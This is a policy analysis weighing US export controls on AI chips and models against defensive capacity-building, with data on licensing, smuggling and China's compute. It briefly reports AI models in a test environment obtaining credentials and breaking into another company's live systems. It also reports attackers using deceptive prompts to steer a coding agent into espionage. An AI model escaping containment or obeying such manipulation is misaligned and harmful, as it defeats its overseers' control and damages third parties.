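# Export controls and capacity-building as ways to manage AI security risk: their expected effects compared

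## The two instruments, the risks they address and how to compare them

Governments have two broad ways to reduce the security risks of artificial intelligence. They can restrict who gets chips, computing power and models. The main legal tool for this is the export control, which requires a government licence before a good, software, a technology or a service goes to certain countries, persons or uses. They can also invest in the people, agencies, tools and rules that prevent, detect, withstand and recover from attacks, which is usually called capacity-building. The United States uses both at once, often against overlapping threats, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them reduced the risk.

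### How an export control works

The US export control system matters most for AI because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and US rules still apply when those chips move from one country to another. The relevant part of the system covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, each with a classification number. An exporter finds its product's number and checks a chart to see whether that number needs a licence for the destination country. It then has to check the buyer and the use. An unlisted product can still need a licence if the exporter knows that it will end up in a weapons programme, or if the buyer is on the Entity List, a US register of organisations that officials consider a security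 risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains that, under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which has nine days for an initial review. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of interagency committees and can reach the President. The rules allow 90 days for the whole process. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a think-tank survey of technology exporters, only a few events can pause the count, such as a wait for the applicant to answer a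 question.

The effect of export controls depends as much on how officials decide licence applications as on what is on the list. In January 2026, for instance, BIS changed how it reviews applications for advanced chips with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. These figures come from one administration's criticism of another, but they show that the same list can work as a near-ban or as a much looser restriction.

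To enforce the controls, BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of them after the goods had shipped. Its agents also investigate suspected violations, which can lead to fines or prison. Much of this work concerns diversion, the movement of a controlled good from a lawful buyer to a forbidden one. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

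A government can apply export controls to AI at three points in the supply chain. The earliest is the equipment that makes chips. Cutting off a rival's access to it has little effect on the rival's computing power this year, but limits how many good chips it can make later. US rules of 2022 and 2023 cover both advanced chips and this equipment, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office. Dutch and Japanese firms also make some of the key machines, so the US needed their governments to align their rules with its own.

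The chips themselves, and the processing power they provide, known as compute, are further along. Chips are physical and expensive, which makes them easier to track than software. But a company can rent chips in another country over a network without any goods crossing a border. In November 2026, BIS (2026) extended its controls to this remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

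The last point is the model. A rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. Weights are the trained numbers that make a model work, and a closed model is one that users reach only through its developer's service or an approved host. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for two models from the AI developer Anthropic by sending the company a letter. Officials can still require a licence for a particular model in this way, even though the November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights from the control list.

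### What counts as capacity-building

Capacity-building is less clearly defined than export controls and has no single statute or licensing office. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call its aim "resilience", meaning the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Its activities vary widely, but all of them still help if the attacker already has the technology.

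Some capacity-building measures provide warning. Testing institutes are government bodies that measure what AI models can do. The British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, within a week of its announcement in July 2026. A test doesn't block attacks by itself, so its value depends on how others use the result. Some of that work falls to cyber defence agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which warn companies and public bodies about threats and advise them on how to fix weaknesses in their defences.

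Other programmes give defenders better tools. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition, which ended in August 2025, for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. Developers can also give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, so that the defenders can find flaws in their software before attackers get a similar model.

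Physical safeguards limit access to the materials an attacker needs. Someone planning a biological attack with an AI model's help still has to obtain DNA, equipment and practical skill, and a company that screens its DNA orders can stop them whichever model gave the advice. Finally, response and recovery measures include crisis plans for after a major cyberattack, stocks of protective equipment, and factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production.

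Early access is a borderline case between the two instruments, because it helps only if everyone else has to wait. That wait is a restriction, but it is not an export control when a company chooses it freely and no law requires a licence.

### Three kinds of risk

People who argue about these policies often have different dangers in mind. One is a rival state's military and intelligence use of AI, which is the official reason for the US chip rules. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes the rules as a way to restrict chips that could help China develop AI-powered military systems.

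Misuse by criminals or terrorists is a different problem because they are numerous, mostly unknown, and have far less money than a state. They can still do great damage. In 2022, before AI played much part in such attacks, a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica's government to declare a national emergency. AI could make these campaigns cheaper and more frequent, since the need for skilled labour has been the main limit on their number.

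Accidents and loss of control can occur without a hostile person. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to human failures of containment. The more extreme worry is an AI system that its developers cannot stop or correct. Export licences do little to control what a developer runs in its own domestic test environment, and patching other people's software limits the damage but does not address the cause.

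### Frontier risk, fixed-capability risk and the adaptation buffer

Knowing who causes a risk is not enough to decide which instrument suits it. The policy researcher Helen Toner draws a more useful distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starting from two opposing trends. The cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls fast. She writes that a task that takes a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

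A frontier risk depends on who has the most capable systems. An example is the risk, for the United States, that China's armed forces will have better AI than US forces do. Keeping up at the frontier takes clusters of perhaps hundreds of thousands of leading chips, which a government has some hope of finding and limiting. A fixed-capability risk begins once attackers have a certain level of capability, however much more capable the best systems are. Toner's example is a model that can help a novice hack the US power grid. Every year, more people can get a model that reaches a given threshold.

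The two distinctions match only partly. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had used deceptive prompts to make Anthropic's coding agent do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign was intelligence work by a rival state, but it depended on a commercial product and largely open-source tools, and a ban on selling chips to China would not have stopped it.

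Some people object that the frontier matters even for fixed-capability risks, because defenders with the newest model can protect themselves against attackers with last year's. Toner accepts this up to a point, but somebody has to install the defence. A hospital with old computers and two technicians gets no protection from a frontier model that it cannot afford or does not know how to use.

Toner's own proposal is based on what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which defenders can prepare. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by slowing the capability's spread. They can also forecast the capability earlier so that defenders start preparing sooner. For a fixed-capability risk, a restriction mostly gives defenders time to prepare. If it delays attackers by six months and the power companies do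 nothing in those months, it does little more than postpone the attacks. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short even for defenders who work hard, and she does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

### Four questions for every case

A chip rule and a patching campaign are awkward to compare directly because they produce very different records. Four questions apply to both, though the answers look different for each.

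| Question | A control on AI chips | A programme to patch hospital software |
|---|---|---|
| Access: did the policy change what the other side could get? | Fewer chips reach the rival, counting smuggled, rented and home-made ones | Usually not: attackers keep the same models and tools |
| Capability: did that change what it could do? | The rival trains weaker models or runs fewer copies of them | The same tools get attackers into fewer hospitals |
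| Security outcome: did that change security? | The rival has less usable military power than it would have had | Fewer attacks succeed, or they do less harm |
| Cost: what did it take? | Lost sales, slow licences, a push for the rival to build its own industry | Budgets, scarce specialists, systems offline during repairs |

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. The Soviet Union bought 4,000 Xerox photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them idle years later, and 85 per cent of design offices were still copying drawings by hand. Darrow Godeski Merton, a US Foreign Service officer, uses this case in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* to show how badly Soviet industry absorbed Western technology. Capability had hardly improved despite much better access. Similarly, weakening a rival's capability may not reduce the risk, because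 its models can be worse than it wanted but still good enough for its missiles.

Governments mostly publish figures about access or their own activity. The law requires the BIS annual report to address the effect of controls on threats to national security. For the 2025 fiscal year, BIS called the effect "positive" and then reported that it had processed about 30,500 licence applications, taking 62 days each on average. It also reported that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. These figures don't show whether the controls weakened any army. The penalties are ambiguous even as a measure of enforcement, since they can rise because agents catch more smugglers or because there is more smuggling to catch.

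BIS has a more careful method. *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, a presentation by Kevin Coyne, the head of its technology evaluation office, proposes checking whether legal trade stopped, how much moved through third countries and whether the rival's own production advanced. These are good measures of access and, in part, capability. But under "national security impact" the presentation lists the rival's market share, domestic research and investments, with nothing on attacks or military strength. The access data are also rough. Chinese imports from Malaysia in the customs category that includes AI servers rose from $33.6 million in November 2023 to $405 million in December 2024, which looks like rerouting, but the category also covers other processing units.

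Counting funded staff is no better as a measure. GAO found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024. Of the 182 extra positions, 104 went to a new office with a different mission, while the side of the bureau that handles licences grew from 217 positions to 218. A cyber defence agency's headcount could mislead in the same way, and even a well-staffed agency may have little effect on how many attacks succeed.

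Members of Congress still want an answer to the security question. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the State Department to report on the impact and effectiveness of the chip controls on China. A House committee advanced it in April 2026, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026).

Each case needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, as well as better data on outcomes. In 1986 the CIA put the Soviet chip industry eight to nine years behind the American one. It judged that Western controls, which had been in force for decades, were only "possibly" a factor, and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Without that assessment, someone might credit the controls with the gap. A control can even narrow a gap in the long run if it pushes the rival into building what it used to buy.

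The effects of capacity-building are hard to measure because a year without incidents may only mean that nobody attacked, while an agency that gets better at detection will report more intrusions than before. Researchers can sometimes compare organisations that took part with others that did not, whereas chip controls on China have no comparison group. But such comparisons can mislead. IBM's survey of data breaches, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that organisations making heavy use of AI in their security saved more than $2 million per incident on average, but those organisations may also have had better staff and newer systems to begin with.

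The calculation should also include the burden on the country imposing the controls. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1958 that export controls should reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify that burden, including any loss of the imposing country's own military strength. Part of the burden is delay. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, senators complained that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, against 38 in 2023; BIS instead compared the 62 days with 60 in 2024. Larger burdens are harder to attribute to a policy. Merton blames satellite export controls introduced in 1999 for a fall in the US share of the world commercial market from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. But that comparison starts four years before the controls did, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

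## The arguments for restricting access and for building defences

Most people in this debate accept that AI will make some attacks easier and that rival armed forces want it, but they disagree about what governments can do. Some want to restrict access to chips and models, while others would concentrate on building defences. Helen Toner would slow the spread of dangerous abilities for a while and use the time to prepare. The Trump administration and some analysts would sell China more chips, because they think strict controls harm the United States more than they help it.

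### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for restricting access as a defence against terrorists, because they are less predictable and harder to deter than rival superpowers. It proposes a separate plan for the superpowers, in which each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that could let another dominate it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors start by comparing AI chips to enriched uranium, which states track to keep it away from terrorists. States could also track AI chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are worth tracking because compute largely determines how capable a model is. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

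Their plan has three parts. Under "compute security", anyone selling a high-end chip would need a licence that names the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. The chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "information security" to mean protecting model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. They consider security against a superpower implausible. Such security could take years of extreme effort and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies.

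The last part is safeguards on the models themselves. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check users' identities before giving people such as virologists access to restricted abilities. Anyone can remove these safeguards once somebody publishes a model's weights, so the three want an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. They expect China to see the need for a ban, since it has no more interest than the United States in arming terrorists.

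In a direct reply, Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could start by watching large enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is similar because of the falling costs she describes.

The correlation between compute and test scores doesn't refute her argument, because it shows that more compute gives a better model, not that a particular dangerous skill will always need as much compute as it does today. For hacking, the ban may already be too late. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that nobody can now restrict these abilities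 to friendly actors. A ban limited to virology may be more likely to work because its target is narrower.

### Holding back China's AI

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a different argument for restricting access, focused on the Chinese state. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from the policy it recommends, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

On this account, Chinese labs have talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few good chips. Better algorithms can't make up for the shortage, because finding them takes experiments that need compute. Chinese models are still only months behind, which Anthropic attributes to two workarounds. Chinese labs get around the chip controls by smuggling chips in or using data centres abroad. They also use distillation, training their models on the outputs of better ones, often through thousands of fraudulent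 accounts. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both.

Anthropic expects such a lead to matter because a government can put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years". It cites Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026 and which can independently find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Anthropic adds that a comfortable lead would reduce the pressure on American companies to skip safety tests and give the US more influence in talks with China about AI safety.

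Some of the gaps in the export controls are no longer disputed. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained at the same hearing of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Scott concluded that the government must close these gaps, but someone who doubts the controls could take the same facts as a sign that attempts to close them will fail.

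A common objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the think tank CSIS, responds to this in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He accepts that the controls made China want self-reliance more. Chinese leaders treated US action against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 as a turning point. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to replacing American suppliers, before any significant control applied to it.

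But a country that wants a chip industry may not be able to build one. Allen points out that China came to dominate solar cells, and made rapid gains in electric cars, without American export controls to spur it on. Tesla's factory in Shanghai helped develop Chinese suppliers that now also serve Tesla's competitors. Allen infers that the difficulty of the technology predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does.

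Allen also argues that if the United States sold China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and go on funding its own shipyards, so the sales would not preserve the American lead. This example counts against the claim that selling to a rival always slows it down. It is a weaker guide to chips, because submarines have no mass civilian market whose revenue could pay for the next generation. Allen warns against drawing quick lessons from other industries, and says that chip controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms at different times.

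In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Anthropic's assumptions, mainly about how quickly AI will affect national power. His research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took a long time to spread through economies. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would put an equally good model to better use, since its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a year or two is worth less, and the risk of pushing China towards independent chip production matters more.

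Ding also questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites modelling by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors can reduce the danger once capability is high, and he warns that tighter chip controls will make cooperation with China harder.

One of his readers complained that he dismisses the possibility of very rapid progress. His evidence also fits some uses of AI better than others. An army has to retrain people and reorganise before it benefits from a new technology, but a small hacking unit can start using a new model almost at once. A skilled team can move fast. With access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic's "weeks" may therefore be about right for cyber operations but much too short for the rest of a military.

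### Building resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also start from nuclear weapons, but draw the opposite conclusion. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, and feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck in AI, because the techniques are well known and other states can match the best models within months. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that chips are the bottleneck. Chips may well limit who can train the next frontier model, but they do much less to limit who can download and run an older one.

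Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if chip controls fail to contain a dangerous ability, officials will want to limit open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish or where they may work. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They call chip controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, but think the controls do little to keep capabilities from spreading.

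They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

Advocates of building defences cite computer security as their main precedent. When worms began to spread through the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching, rather than restricting computers. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have still fared well, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they test. These advocates admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

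In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, argues that resilience can also help a country compete. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are, and expects "normal AI accidents" for the same reason. In his view, a country's long-run position therefore depends on the benefit it gets from AI minus the cost of its accidents and attacks. In his illustration, one country gets advanced AI first, and a second gets it later but has 5 per cent lower costs from incidents. Given enough time, the second pulls ahead. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only how resilience could decide the contest.

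A more practical advantage is that most resilience measures work even if nobody knows who caused the problem. A power company that can return to manual control can restore supply whether a criminal, a foreign agency or its own faulty AI agent caused the failure. An export licence, by contrast, is useful only if officials know who will end up with the goods.

Supporters of resilience concede much of the case against it. Resilience needs laws, money, early warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on funding and organising it underwhelming. They suspect that this is part of the appeal of restriction, which a president can impose alone. They would rather repair ordinary government, but a country that can't do so soon has a reason not to rely on resilience.

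Events after Mythos add to the doubt. Aspen Digital reviewed the following months and found that new models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. That weakens the precedent of the older flaw-finding tools, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. That is very little time for the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list as poorly defended. Jackson adds that firms may not invest in protection if they expect trouble to reach them through a less careful partner.

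Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that keeping advanced models from bad actors may take money and political attention away from improving cyber defences. If so, governments can't simply add one policy to the other. Jackson says he is not arguing against prevention. Resilience does little against a rival army with better AI, and relying on it is risky where a single successful attack could start a pandemic.

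### Delaying the spread and using the time

Toner agrees with supporters of restriction that terrorists will try to use AI for major attacks and that one successful attack could kill thousands or even millions. She also agrees with their critics that trying to permanently stop the spread of AI would be ineffective and intrusive. But she complains that many in the open-source community end the argument there, although the danger remains.

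She proposes lengthening the adaptation buffer and making full use of it. She supports limited steps, such as keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, together with large and urgent defensive projects. She also wants companies to keep testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. Writing in 2025, she thought such tests had already given a warning for known pathogens.

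Her view of chip controls follows from her distinction between frontier and fixed-capability risks. She supports the controls as a possible tool against frontier risks, but calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight AI chips in a basement. She doubts that location checks built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

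Toner suspects that part of the disagreement comes from a misunderstanding. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, she finds that many want a delay of only a year or two and worry at least as much about AI escaping human control. Kapoor and Narayanan, on the other side of the debate, accept that government tests before a model's release could give defenders more time. They disagree with her mostly about how much effort to put into the delay.

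Toner is most pessimistic about the buffer if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Progress since then has made this worry more serious. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities now double every four months, instead of every eight, and an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. In seven months, capabilities more than triple at the new rate but would not quite have doubled at the old one, so defenders have to prepare for a much bigger change in the same time.

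Toner also worried that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders almost no time. There are signs of this too. Aspen Digital says open-weight models are getting close to matching Anthropic's closed models when combined with software that lets them use tools and work through long tasks.

### Loosening the controls

In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-end AI chip. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends the decision. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks.

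The argument for a blockade depends on superintelligence being close and on only the best chips being able to produce it. Delaying China by a few years could then give the United States a permanent advantage, which would justify a very costly blockade. But if progress has slowed, there is no such advantage to gain, and the blockade mainly shuts American firms out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and leaves room for Chinese chipmakers to grow. In February 2026, Brookings judged that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and added that Chinese companies were producing strong models anyway, including one with similar coding abilities that relied entirely on Chinese chips.

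Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts". Yet he and his co-author Tal Feldman think much depends on whether AI progress speeds up or levels off. If superintelligence is achievable, they would tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them.

The claim that progress had hit a wall was wrong. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, rose from roughly 60 per cent at the start of 2025 to about 80 per cent a year later, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most of that rise came before the Brookings commentary appeared in February, and Mythos then scored 93 per cent in April. The commentary's reasoning now supports strict controls more strongly than it did when it was published, though these scores don't prove that superintelligence is near. The commentary also doesn't account for the possibility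 that a model can matter to armies and spies well before it is superintelligent, as Mythos does.

The point about strong Chinese models still stands because it doesn't depend on a plateau. Brookings takes those models as a sign that the controls don't work, whereas Anthropic attributes them to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation.

Supporters of chip sales have another argument, which doesn't depend on progress being slow. They want the world to rely on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has equated winning the AI race with market share. His colleagues point to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei won customers abroad because the West had no comparable package. Supporters argue that if American chips are easy to buy, other countries will build on them and adopt American models and standards too. They also expect this to leave Chinese chipmakers with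 fewer customers and American ones with more money for research.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) replies most directly, arguing that American AI chips can run any model, whereas Huawei's 5G equipment ties buyers to Huawei's software. Of 103 Chinese models from 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, but this didn't make their developers buy American models. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the US order promoting AI exports, has acknowledged that the US could help build data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models. AI Frontiers suggests renting out chips in American data centres instead, which would bring in steady revenue and let the owners check customers and stop dangerous uses.

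Later events have not supported the dependence argument. Ding notes that even Perplexity, an American AI company, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model. Chinese labs still want American chips, so they depend somewhat on American hardware. But Allen argues that China would never trust the supply to last and would keep building its own industry whatever Washington promised. Rapid progress also means the US gives up more with each chip it sells, because a chip can run a more capable model than it could a year earlier.

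### The factual claims behind the disagreement

People also differ over how much government power they will accept and which dangers they fear most. But much of the argument depends on factual claims:

- How fast the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Toner's case needs a rapid fall, while Hendrycks and his co-authors need chips to remain an obstacle for terrorists.
- How much compute the controls really take from Chinese labs, allowing for smuggling and rented chips, and how far this sets back their models.
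- Whether the controls make China's chip industry grow faster than it would have grown anyway.
- How long armed forces and intelligence agencies need to turn a better model into usable power.
- Whether hospitals, utilities and other weak targets can repair their systems before attackers get comparable models.
- Whether restrictions give defenders useful time or draw money and attention away from them.
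- Whether buyers of American chips stay dependent on them, and whether this gives the United States any influence over the models they run.
- How soon AI could give whoever has it first a lead that nobody else can close.

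## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

The US rules on AI chips offer the best evidence on how much export controls reduce Chinese labs' access to compute, and whether they make China's own chip industry grow faster. The evidence is messy because BIS has rewritten the rules almost every year since 2022 and has sometimes allowed what it had just banned.

### How the rules changed

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip reached two technical limits. One was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The A100 also reached the other limit, which was for the speed at which a chip exchanges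 data with other chips. That speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by keeping the processing speed of the A100 and H100 but slowing the connections between chips. The new chips were nearly as good as the originals, and Chinese customers could buy them without a licence. They bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year, according to an estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

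In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits and only 15 per cent of an H100's. But the H20 had very fast memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company runs a finished model rather than trains one. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s.

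The October 2022 rule also covered the machines that make advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the best lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. That is half the density of the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

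In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data, to its export controls. Chinese firms had anticipated this and stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, so the control had little effect at first. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put model weights on the control list, would also have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies could have bought freely, while most other countries would have faced a cap on their total purchases. One aim was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration never enforced the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure which parts still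 applied until BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. It reversed this in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. From January 2026, according to the news site Forkast, BIS considered licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which is more powerful than the H20, meets both limits with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit at roughly 36,000. Beijing then refused to let Chinese firms buy the H200. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes shipments stuck in "regulatory limbo" while the Chinese government promoted domestic chips.

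Forkast puts more of the blame on the US, which had attached six conditions to the licences, including independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments. Either way, China's low legal imports since mid-2025 are partly its own choice and not solely the result of US policy.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. Fortune (2025) describes press reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Such arrangements were generally legal if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not plan a prohibited use.

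The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. BIS announced it on 15 November. The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), made the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November. Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and it includes customers from Macau. The press has sometimes wrongly described it as covering data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

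The threshold for "significant" is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips for their recommendation systems, which BIS does not consider a comparable threat.

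The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if they report their shipments.

BIS did all this by regulating what happens to the chips after export, since export control law mainly covers goods and technology, not cloud services. This leaves gaps. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. A company could also rent from many unconnected sites that each stay under the threshold, which would work poorly for training one large model but well enough for running many copies of a small one.

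Even so, companies reacted strongly at first. Within about two weeks, according to reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. Some of this may be temporary caution while companies work out what the rule means.

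### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 14 per cent, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest figure is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Chinese ownership at just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. Each of the top American cloud companies owns more than that, and Google alone has about a quarter. The figure includes Huawei's chips and those that Chinese customers bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, but leaves out smuggled chips and anything that Chinese companies rent abroad.

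ChinaTalk tried to count everything and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Readers can rebuild the lower estimates step by step from its breakdown, using the same world total of about 20 million.

| Chips counted | Running total, H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
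| Plus other Chinese chipmakers | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to the figure for ownership. The third is close to another estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that about 10 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China. This estimate is based on customs records and Chinese production data. It probably includes some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs officers often record servers that the sending country never reported as going to China.

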